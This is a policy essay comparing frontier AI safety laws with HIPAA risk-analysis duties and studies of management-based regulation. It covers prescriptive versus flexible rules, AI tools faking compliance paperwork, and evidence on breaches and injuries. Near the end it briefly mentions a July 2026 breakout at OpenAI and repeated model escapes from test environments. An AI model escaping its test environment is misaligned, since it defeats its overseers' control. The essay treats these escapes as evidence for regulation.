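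Other interviewees found such rules too rigid. RAND gives the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would mean fencing a large part of an open campus, when better locks on one building would be more effective. A security expert also warned that organisations can treat prescriptive rules as a checklist and assume they are secure once they have completed it.

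Flexible rules avoid requiring useless measures, such as a fence that serves no purpose, but they let a firm spend too little. Mitch and colleagues therefore think it critical that the regulator reviews and approves each firm's plan. Reviewing and approving plans for more than a million health organisations would be hard, and small providers have struggled to write risk assessments at all.

A flexible regime can still become outdated. The chemical programme set 18 outcomes and let each facility choose how to reach them, but an outside review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some facilities no longer considered the guidance relevant.

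RAND could not determine which type of rule gives the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are. Several of its points about rigidity and clarity each rest on a single interview. The comparison is a good guide to how each type of rule tends to fail, but it is weak evidence for choosing one over another.

Two of its observations apply differently to frontier AI. A state has so few large developers that it could approve every plan, and a company with revenue above $500 million can't claim that it has nobody to write a risk assessment.

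### Where the AI laws stand

The table runs roughly from the most open duty to the most specific, with the two versions of the Security Rule for comparison.

| Law or code | What it fixes | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Security Rule, current | The duty to analyse risks and reduce them to a reasonable level | The method and most safeguards |
| California, SB 53 | Topics for the safety framework; a report with each new model | Tests, capability thresholds and safeguards |
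| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same topics, described "in detail" | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A similar framework, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same, except whether to have an auditor |
| EU code of practice | The steps of the assessment, four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess, and outside testing with exceptions | How much risk to accept, and many of the safeguards |
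| Security Rule, proposed | The contents of the analysis, several safeguards and a timetable for tests | How to deal with any other risk it finds |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions and requirements. Each law lists the topics a developer's framework must cover, but a developer could cover each one in a few sentences. None specifies what an assessment of a particular model must contain the way the proposed Security Rule does for a hospital's risk assessment.

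A law can be specific about checking compliance and leave everything else open, as the Illinois act does. An auditor will be able to establish whether a developer followed its framework, but the act requires no specific safeguards to compare the framework with.

The EU code is the most detailed of the four on method. It requires every signatory to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also lists security measures for protecting model weights and accepts alternatives that achieve the same objective, much as the payment card standard does.

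New York nearly chose an outcome-based rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The 2026 amendments replaced that approach with California's template.

### The case for a light duty

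The best argument for leaving the contents of a risk assessment open is that nobody yet knows what they should be. Suppose California had required a particular biology test in 2025, with a pass mark. Anthropic's clearest evaluations have since saturated, so the law might now require the company to run a test that no longer measures anything, leaving staff less time to design a better one. AEI's October 2026 report *Regulating the Frontier* makes this argument more generally and adds that mandated transparency still holds developers to their safety commitments.

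Cost is a second reason for caution. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite estimates that quality requirements for nuclear plants account for 23% of what the plants pay for concrete and 41% of what they pay for steel. Some of that money improves safety, but some probably pays only for paperwork. A legislator who mandates a safeguard before anyone knows whether it works risks making companies pay mostly for paperwork.

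Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a first step that builds the evidence for later rules without stopping the technology from developing. On this view, SB 53 needs to produce the information for working out the right safeguards, but it doesn't need to contain them.

But first steps can last a long time. HHS issued its open-ended duty in 2003, took almost 22 years to propose a detailed replacement, and still hasn't adopted it. Disclosure also produces useful evidence only if developers disclose specifics. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 allows for the possibility that it will become outdated, but relies on an agency's annual report to prompt any change.

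### The case for a detailed duty

Stanford Law School's analysis scored SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. It found the act partly aligned with three and only vaguely aligned with five. The other two, data stewardship and explainability, were absent from it. The analysis concluded that the act provides "disclosure of intentions", whereas the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

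The score itself warrants some scepticism because the principles include intellectual property rights in training data, which have little to do with catastrophe. The phrase is still a fair description, because a hospital that disclosed its intention to consider encryption would not make its patients any safer by doing so.

A stronger argument for a specific duty is that firms have less reason to skimp on security when they trust that their rivals must meet the same standard, as Mitch and colleagues observe. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because a careful developer that stops alone may only fall behind. An open duty doesn't solve this problem, because each developer writes its own rules and the least careful can write the weakest. If every developer must have a particular safeguard before release, none can gain an advantage by going without it, at least among companies the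 law can reach.

Detail also takes away the reward for vague promises, because a developer can't delete a sentence that the legislature wrote.

### Fixing the structure and leaving the science open

The two arguments are mostly about different parts of the duty, so they conflict less than they seem to. The argument from fast-changing science applies to tests, scores and safeguards against new dangers. It hardly applies to an inventory, because a developer will need to know which models it is running however much they improve.

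A drafter could therefore require every developer to record, before it tests a model:

- which models and versions the assessment covers
- which tests it will run, and why it chose them
- what result would cross each capability threshold
- what it will do if the model crosses one, and who will decide

These requirements would make the developer write down a result that would change its decision, which a vague framework would not. The regulator could then reject an answer such as "we will consider the results as a whole". The requirements do not specify which biology test to use, so a better test next year would not require a new law.

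Fixed safeguards make sense where the science is settled and developers are alike. Multi-factor authentication for anyone who can copy a model's weights is a good candidate, but a filter against biological misuse is a poor one because the best design may change within months. In either case, the law can accept an alternative that the developer shows to be as good, so that no developer has to adopt a safeguard that would be useless in its situation.

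Definitions need the most care, because they determine whether the rest of the law applies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments agree on the broad outline of frontier AI regulation but disagree about key definitions and scope. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the EU duty to report incidents depends on a single, unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

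Listing what a risk assessment must contain still can't ensure that the contents are good. Under the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, large developers would need a certificate that they comply with the framework they chose, and for very large developers an independent body would also judge whether their safety practices are adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. MD Anderson could have described its laptop problem perfectly and passed a paperwork check, but someone reviewing adequacy would have asked why encrypting the laptops was taking so long.

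It is unclear how much of this California can do without a new law, although Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers treat the level of detail in frameworks as the state's choice. New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power.

### When AI writes the documents

A detailed duty costs less to comply with if software can do the work. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance, and expect AI systems to run evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and send disclosures to regulators. They distinguish administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product.

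The difference is large for a frontier developer. Suppose AI cuts the cost of writing a model report from $200,000 to $2,000. Waiting 30 days for a safeguard, as in the earlier example, would still cost the developer about $55 million in revenue. Law professor Paul Ohm expects the cost of compliance to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think more of it will remain. They seem to be right, at least about duties like this one, because no one can automate waiting.

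Some of the substantive work of risk assessment will also get easier. A tool with access to a hospital's network could search every machine for patient data every night. A developer could have an AI system compare every new tool or permission with the assumptions in the developer's last assessment, a tedious task that people tend to skip.

But AI also makes it harder to tell whether paperwork reflects a real assessment. HIPAA auditors could recognise a template manual because nobody had adapted it to the clinic. An AI tool can work the clinic's name, software and staff into every page, and add a plausible rating with reasons for each laptop, without anyone having looked at a laptop. A rule that lists what the assessment must contain is especially easy to satisfy this way, since a tool can fill in every heading. A duty to encrypt is much harder to fake, because a tester can check the disk.

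Lawmakers who expect such tools should ask for scan logs, raw test results and dated approvals as well as a written assessment. These records are harder to invent consistently than prose, and an inspector can compare them with the machines. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that using a compliance tool properly could count as evidence of compliance. That is reasonable only if the tool scans the laptops rather than just writing about them.

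Regulators could use the same technology. Software that compared a hospital's analysis with its inventory would let OCR's overloaded investigators start with the gaps. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best when regulators also automate some of their own work. Otherwise an agency could receive far more pages than its staff can read.

They also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can bring compliance costs below a set level. For example, HHS could require a data-flow map from small dental practices once a tool can produce a reliable one for $500. This would answer much of the objection about small providers.

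Triggers work less well for frontier AI. A model able to automate most of a developer's compliance might already be one of the models the law is meant to control, so the duty could take effect too late. And a duty to hold back a dangerous model might never take effect, because most of its cost is lost sales, which AI doesn't reduce.

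## Whether required risk assessments reduce harm, and how far health care resembles AI

Making risk assessments cheaper, more detailed or harder to fake is worthwhile only if they make people safer. A law that requires a hospital to list its laptops may lead it to encrypt more of them. But the hospital might have encrypted them anyway, or attackers might find another way in. To measure the law's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

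### What the breach figures can show

Breaches of health data became more common while the Security Rule was in force. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, reported breaches affecting 500 or more people rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022, and smaller ones rose by 10%. OCR said in October 2023 that large breaches involving hacking had risen by 239% in four years, and those involving ransomware by 278%.

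These figures don't prove that the rule failed, because it covered the whole sector and left no similar hospitals for comparison. Suppose large breaches rose from 100 a year to 187. Without the rule, there might have been 250 in the final year, in which case it prevented about a quarter of them, or the same 187, in which case it prevented none.

More hacking is a likelier explanation for most of the rise than changes in reporting habits, since one break-in can expose thousands of records. Reporting habits may have changed too, but if organisations had only become more willing to report, small breaches should have increased about as fast as large ones.

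A growing threat can hide the benefit of a safety programme. In November 2019, just before the pandemic, Ontario's workers' compensation board launched a voluntary programme that rewarded firms for completing safety plans. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared changes in injury rates at 1,680 participating firms with those at matched firms that never joined. Among the earliest firms to join, the programme seemed to make no difference to total injury claims. Excluding COVID-19 claims, however, their injury rate fell by 9% relative to the matched firms.

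Nobody can correct the breach figures in the same way, because ransomware is one of the risks that a hospital's analysis is supposed to address, whereas the Ontario programme was not designed for COVID-19.

### Hospitals that declared a risk analysis

The closest thing to a test of the HIPAA duty comes from the government scheme that paid hospitals to use electronic health records. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2010), the scheme's only privacy and security measure for 2011 was to "conduct or review a security risk analysis" under the HIPAA clause and make any necessary security updates. Hospitals that claimed the money therefore declared that they had done something the Security Rule already required.

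Kwon and Johnson, in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that made this declaration with similar ones that didn't, then compared the changes in their breaches. The results depended on the kind of breach:

- **Breaches by outsiders** fell at first, but did not improve further the following year.
- **Accidental breaches by insiders** rose at first and fell in the long run.
- **Malicious breaches by insiders** showed no link to the declaration.

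The early fall in outside breaches is encouraging, but the risk analysis may not have caused it. The hospitals also had to meet the scheme's other requirements for using electronic records, and mistakes by staff learning new software could explain the early accidents. Matching also accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A hospital with unusually careful managers, for example, might have been both quick to claim the money and good at keeping attackers out.

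*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), by the same two researchers, used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and breaches affect each other. At hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance did not affect actual security. However, the study measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it. OCR's auditors rated about 85% of risk analyses inadequate, so many hospitals that thought they complied may have been wrong, which could hide a benefit from real compliance.

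### Alarm stickers without alarms

Paperwork compliance resembles what research on organisations calls "symbolic adoption", taking up a practice for the sake of appearances. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house with an alarm company's sticker in the window but no alarm. The paper examines whether symbolic adoption explains why hospitals that spend more on security still have breaches.

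One study followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 breaches, and counted the security technologies each hospital used, such as encryption and firewalls. A statistical model then sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. In the "symbolic" group, hospitals with more security technology became steadily more likely to have a breach. In the "substantive" group, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

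The labels should be treated with caution because nobody observed whether any hospital's security was symbolic. The model used the breaches to form the groups, so the symbolic group's bad record can't also be evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches. The hospitals' other characteristics provide somewhat better evidence. As Angst and colleagues predicted, smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to fall into the symbolic group, but teaching hospitals, contrary to their prediction, mostly fell into the substantive group. A small hospital may also have more breaches because it is short of money, even if it takes security seriously.

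When a health system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the system. Their yearly total of breaches jumps from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and drops to 37 in 2007, which suggests that a few large systems strongly influenced the results.

Across all the hospitals, those with more security technology did not have fewer breaches, a finding that doesn't depend on the two labels. The result barely changed when Angst and colleagues accounted for the possibility that breaches were prompting hospitals to buy the technology. It also fits what HIPAA auditors found, which was that some organisations had bought a security product and assumed it satisfied the whole rule.

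In *Leveraging the Private Sector*, Speir describes how Robert Kagan avoided the circular labels in a study of 14 pulp mills. Kagan interviewed managers and classified their attitudes before looking at any pollution figures. Mills run by "true believers" in environmental protection had a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills run by "reluctant compliers". The sample is small, but the result is good evidence that managers' commitment matters in addition to the equipment they buy.

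### When inspectors look past the document

The clearest evidence on paperwork compliance comes from workplace safety. Since 1991, California has required employers to have an injury prevention programme, under which they must survey hazards, fix them, train workers and investigate injuries. RAND compared injury rates at firms before and after state inspections. The table shows RAND's results, as reported by Insurance Journal (2012).

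| What the inspector cited | Share of inspections | Injuries in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of a written programme | About 20% | No effect |
| A specific failing, such as not training workers or not fixing hazards | About 5% | Down by more than 20% |

Firms cited for having no written programme were fined $150 and presumably wrote one, but citations for untrained workers seem to have reduced injuries. At a workplace with 100 employees, the reduction was about one injury a year, worth $15,000 to $50,000.

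The 20% figure may be too high. If inspectors looked harder at firms that had just had a bad year, injuries would probably have fallen afterwards even without a citation. But firms that broke the specific requirements also had higher injury rates than firms that met them, while firms that merely lacked the document did not. John Mendeloff, who led the study, thought the programme had achieved so little because inspectors often did no more than read the employer's document.

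RAND found no evidence that the programme reduced workplace deaths. California's rate of such deaths did not detectably fall after the rule took effect, according to *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012) in the trade magazine ISHN. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

Two voluntary programmes followed a similar pattern. Pennsylvania gives firms 5% off their workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found that injuries fell no faster at participating firms than elsewhere. Injuries did fall at firms that trained their committee members as required, but too many firms ignored the requirements for the programme to have a detectable overall effect. In Ontario, Sivaraj and colleagues found 9% fewer injuries, excluding COVID-19,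 at firms that had completed at least one safety plan.

Firms that follow through may be those that care about safety, and they might have improved without a programme. This is a serious problem for the Pennsylvania and Ontario results. It is less serious in California, where the improvement followed an inspector's citation rather than the firm's own decision to take part.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

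None of these studies compares firms that have to plan with firms that don't. Pollution laws allow that comparison because in the 1990s only 14 states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The laws did not specify what a factory had to change or by how much.

Speir explains that the 14 states already had lower toxic releases before their laws took effect, so a simple comparison showing releases falling much faster in those states is misleading. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, addressed this problem by following about 31,000 individual plants over time. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

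An overlapping study, Bui and Kapon's *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011), tracked nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution prevention programmes cut the average plant's yearly releases by 11% to 15%. These programmes included technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so the figure isn't the effect of planning alone.

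Plants report their own releases, so they could have improved their figures without polluting less. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and reporting penalties changed only the releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This makes widespread faking less likely, because a plant that wanted to fake a reduction would have chosen a chemical that was hard to check.

These results are the best evidence that a planning duty can reduce harm, but factories had a reason to act on their plans that AI developers often lack. A plant that finds it is wasting a chemical can save money by using less of it. Speir mentions small metal-finishing firms that found ways to raise profits and cut pollution by using water and metals more efficiently. Addressing a dangerous capability, however, usually costs an AI developer money.

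Even for pollution control, Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies can work but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection. They later judged that mandatory versions appear to have "the clearest and strongest effects". *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) quotes this view but also warns that there is little evidence. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* likewise describes claims about the merits of different types of regulation as "too often anecdotal".

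On this evidence, a required assessment probably reduces ordinary harm by perhaps a tenth or so, if firms carry out their plans and somebody checks that they do. This is much less certain for AI. California's act has been in force for only eleven months, so for now the evidence has to come from other industries, and health care differs from AI in at least four important ways.

### A million organisations and a handful

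The main lesson from OCR's audits is that regulators should read risk assessments before anything goes wrong, then return to check the corrections. This is much easier to do for AI than for health care, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas HIPAA covers more than a million organisations.

The 85% failure rate in the HIPAA audits applies less well to frontier AI developers. Most of the audited organisations were small and obscure, and research reviewed by Angst and colleagues suggests that highly visible firms are more likely to adopt practices in earnest. Frontier developers are among the most visible companies. But the public mostly sees the documents they publish, so publicity may improve those documents more than it improves unpublished tests.

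Having so few developers also makes it harder to find out whether a law works. Bennear could compare plants in different states, but a developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so one state's law affects the developer's behaviour in all of them. Suppose there are two serious incidents a year on average across all developers, and a law halves that to one. By chance, there would still be two or more incidents in about 26% of years with the law, and one or none in about 41% of years without it. A legislature could wait several years and still not know whether the law had reduced incidents.

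### Familiar threats and new ones

A hospital's assessors can look up how often laptops go missing, and encryption is known to protect the data on a stolen one. MD Anderson, the Texas cancer centre, had identified both the problem and the solution but delayed acting on them. An AI developer could act on a finding immediately and still choose a safeguard that doesn't work. Checking that a finding led to a finished safeguard is therefore a weaker test of safety at an AI company than at a hospital, although a finding that leads to no action is just as bad a sign.

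Recording the reasoning behind an assessment matters more when threats are new. After a new kind of accident, an AI developer can argue more convincingly than a hospital that nobody could have foreseen it. A dated record of the dangers considered would help an honest developer support that claim and a regulator reject a false one.

The RAND study of California workplaces suggested a good use for such records. When inspectors find a violation or investigate an injury, they could ask why the firm's prevention programme didn't prevent it. After the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI, an official could have asked which part of the company's assessment should have identified the weakness in the test environment. The answer would show whether the company had overlooked or misjudged the weakness.

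Developers also gain more than hospitals do from sharing what they learn, because hospitals already have decades of advice on securing laptops. Bui and Kapon found that information from state pollution programmes also helped plants in other states cut their releases, and that it spread mainly through industry networks and less through geographic closeness. HIPAA provides little guidance on how to organise such sharing, since hospitals keep their risk analyses private. A state could ask developers to tell one another about failed safeguards and near misses, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

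### Frequent breaches and rare catastrophes

Hospitals and their contractors report hundreds of large breaches a year. OCR uses those reports to decide what to investigate, and patients can sue over their losses. These investigations and lawsuits depend on harm that is frequent and noticed, so they are poor models for preventing an AI catastrophe.

A long period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of whether a law works. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, and a law halves it to 1 in 200. Fifty years without a catastrophe would then be 61% likely without the law and 78% likely with it. The Environmental Resource Center (2017) reports that the National Academies' committee found that, across high-hazard industries, regulations meant to prevent rare disasters are inherently hard to evaluate.

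Chemical plants are a closer comparison to AI than hospitals are. Since 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals to plan how to prevent accidents, publish worst-case scenarios and report any accidents. About ten years later, Speir still considered it an open question whether the rule had made plants safer. But the accident reports had already shown that accidents were most likely at plants with more hazardous operations and at plants whose parent companies had more debt relative to equity. Inspectors could use these findings to decide which plants to visit first.

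California is collecting much less of this kind of information about AI, because SB 53's definition of an incident left out the break-in at Hugging Face. Reports of smaller incidents would let a regulator compare developers and check their predictions. They would be most useful for dangers that share a cause with those incidents. For example, repeated escapes from test environments are evidence that developers could lose control of a model, but they are of very little use in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

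### Small clinics and expert developers

Some of the organisations that failed OCR's audits did not understand the request. Plain guidance, worked examples and cheap software can help a small dental practice, but a frontier developer already knows more about its models than the state does. HIPAA's lessons about helping people comply therefore matter much less for AI, except perhaps for a company that has only just grown large enough for the laws to cover it.

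A legal duty may not improve security at a developer that already has expertise. In Kwon and Johnson's 2013 study, compliance made no difference at hospitals with mature security operations, the ones that most resemble a frontier developer. A duty to describe precautions that a company has already taken may add little. It can add more if it makes the company run tests it would rather skip or delay a release.

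Independent checking is more important when developers know more than regulators, because a weak biology evaluation is much harder to recognise than a copied template. Bui and Kapon found that penalties worked only on chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Fines for AI developers may likewise work well on release dates and missing reports, but hardly at all on the quality of tests. A state with money to spend should probably hire people who can judge the tests before it raises the fines.

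Even knowledgeable and willing managers may not be able to act. Speir reports that Kagan found economic constraints seemed to stop the most committed mill managers from getting far ahead of their competitors. Kagan also found that the industry's largest improvements came when governments tightened their standards. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

Speir also describes a survey in which Richard Andrews and colleagues asked factory managers how their factories' environmental performance had changed. The managers reported significant improvement in areas that people at the factory control, such as energy use, recycling and leaks. The survey found no comparable progress on air and water pollution, where large cuts usually require investment that only the parent company can approve. This is weak evidence because the survey measured managers' impressions rather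 than actual pollution. But power is divided in much the same way at an AI company, where a safety team can improve its tests and filters by itself but only the company's leaders can delay a launch.
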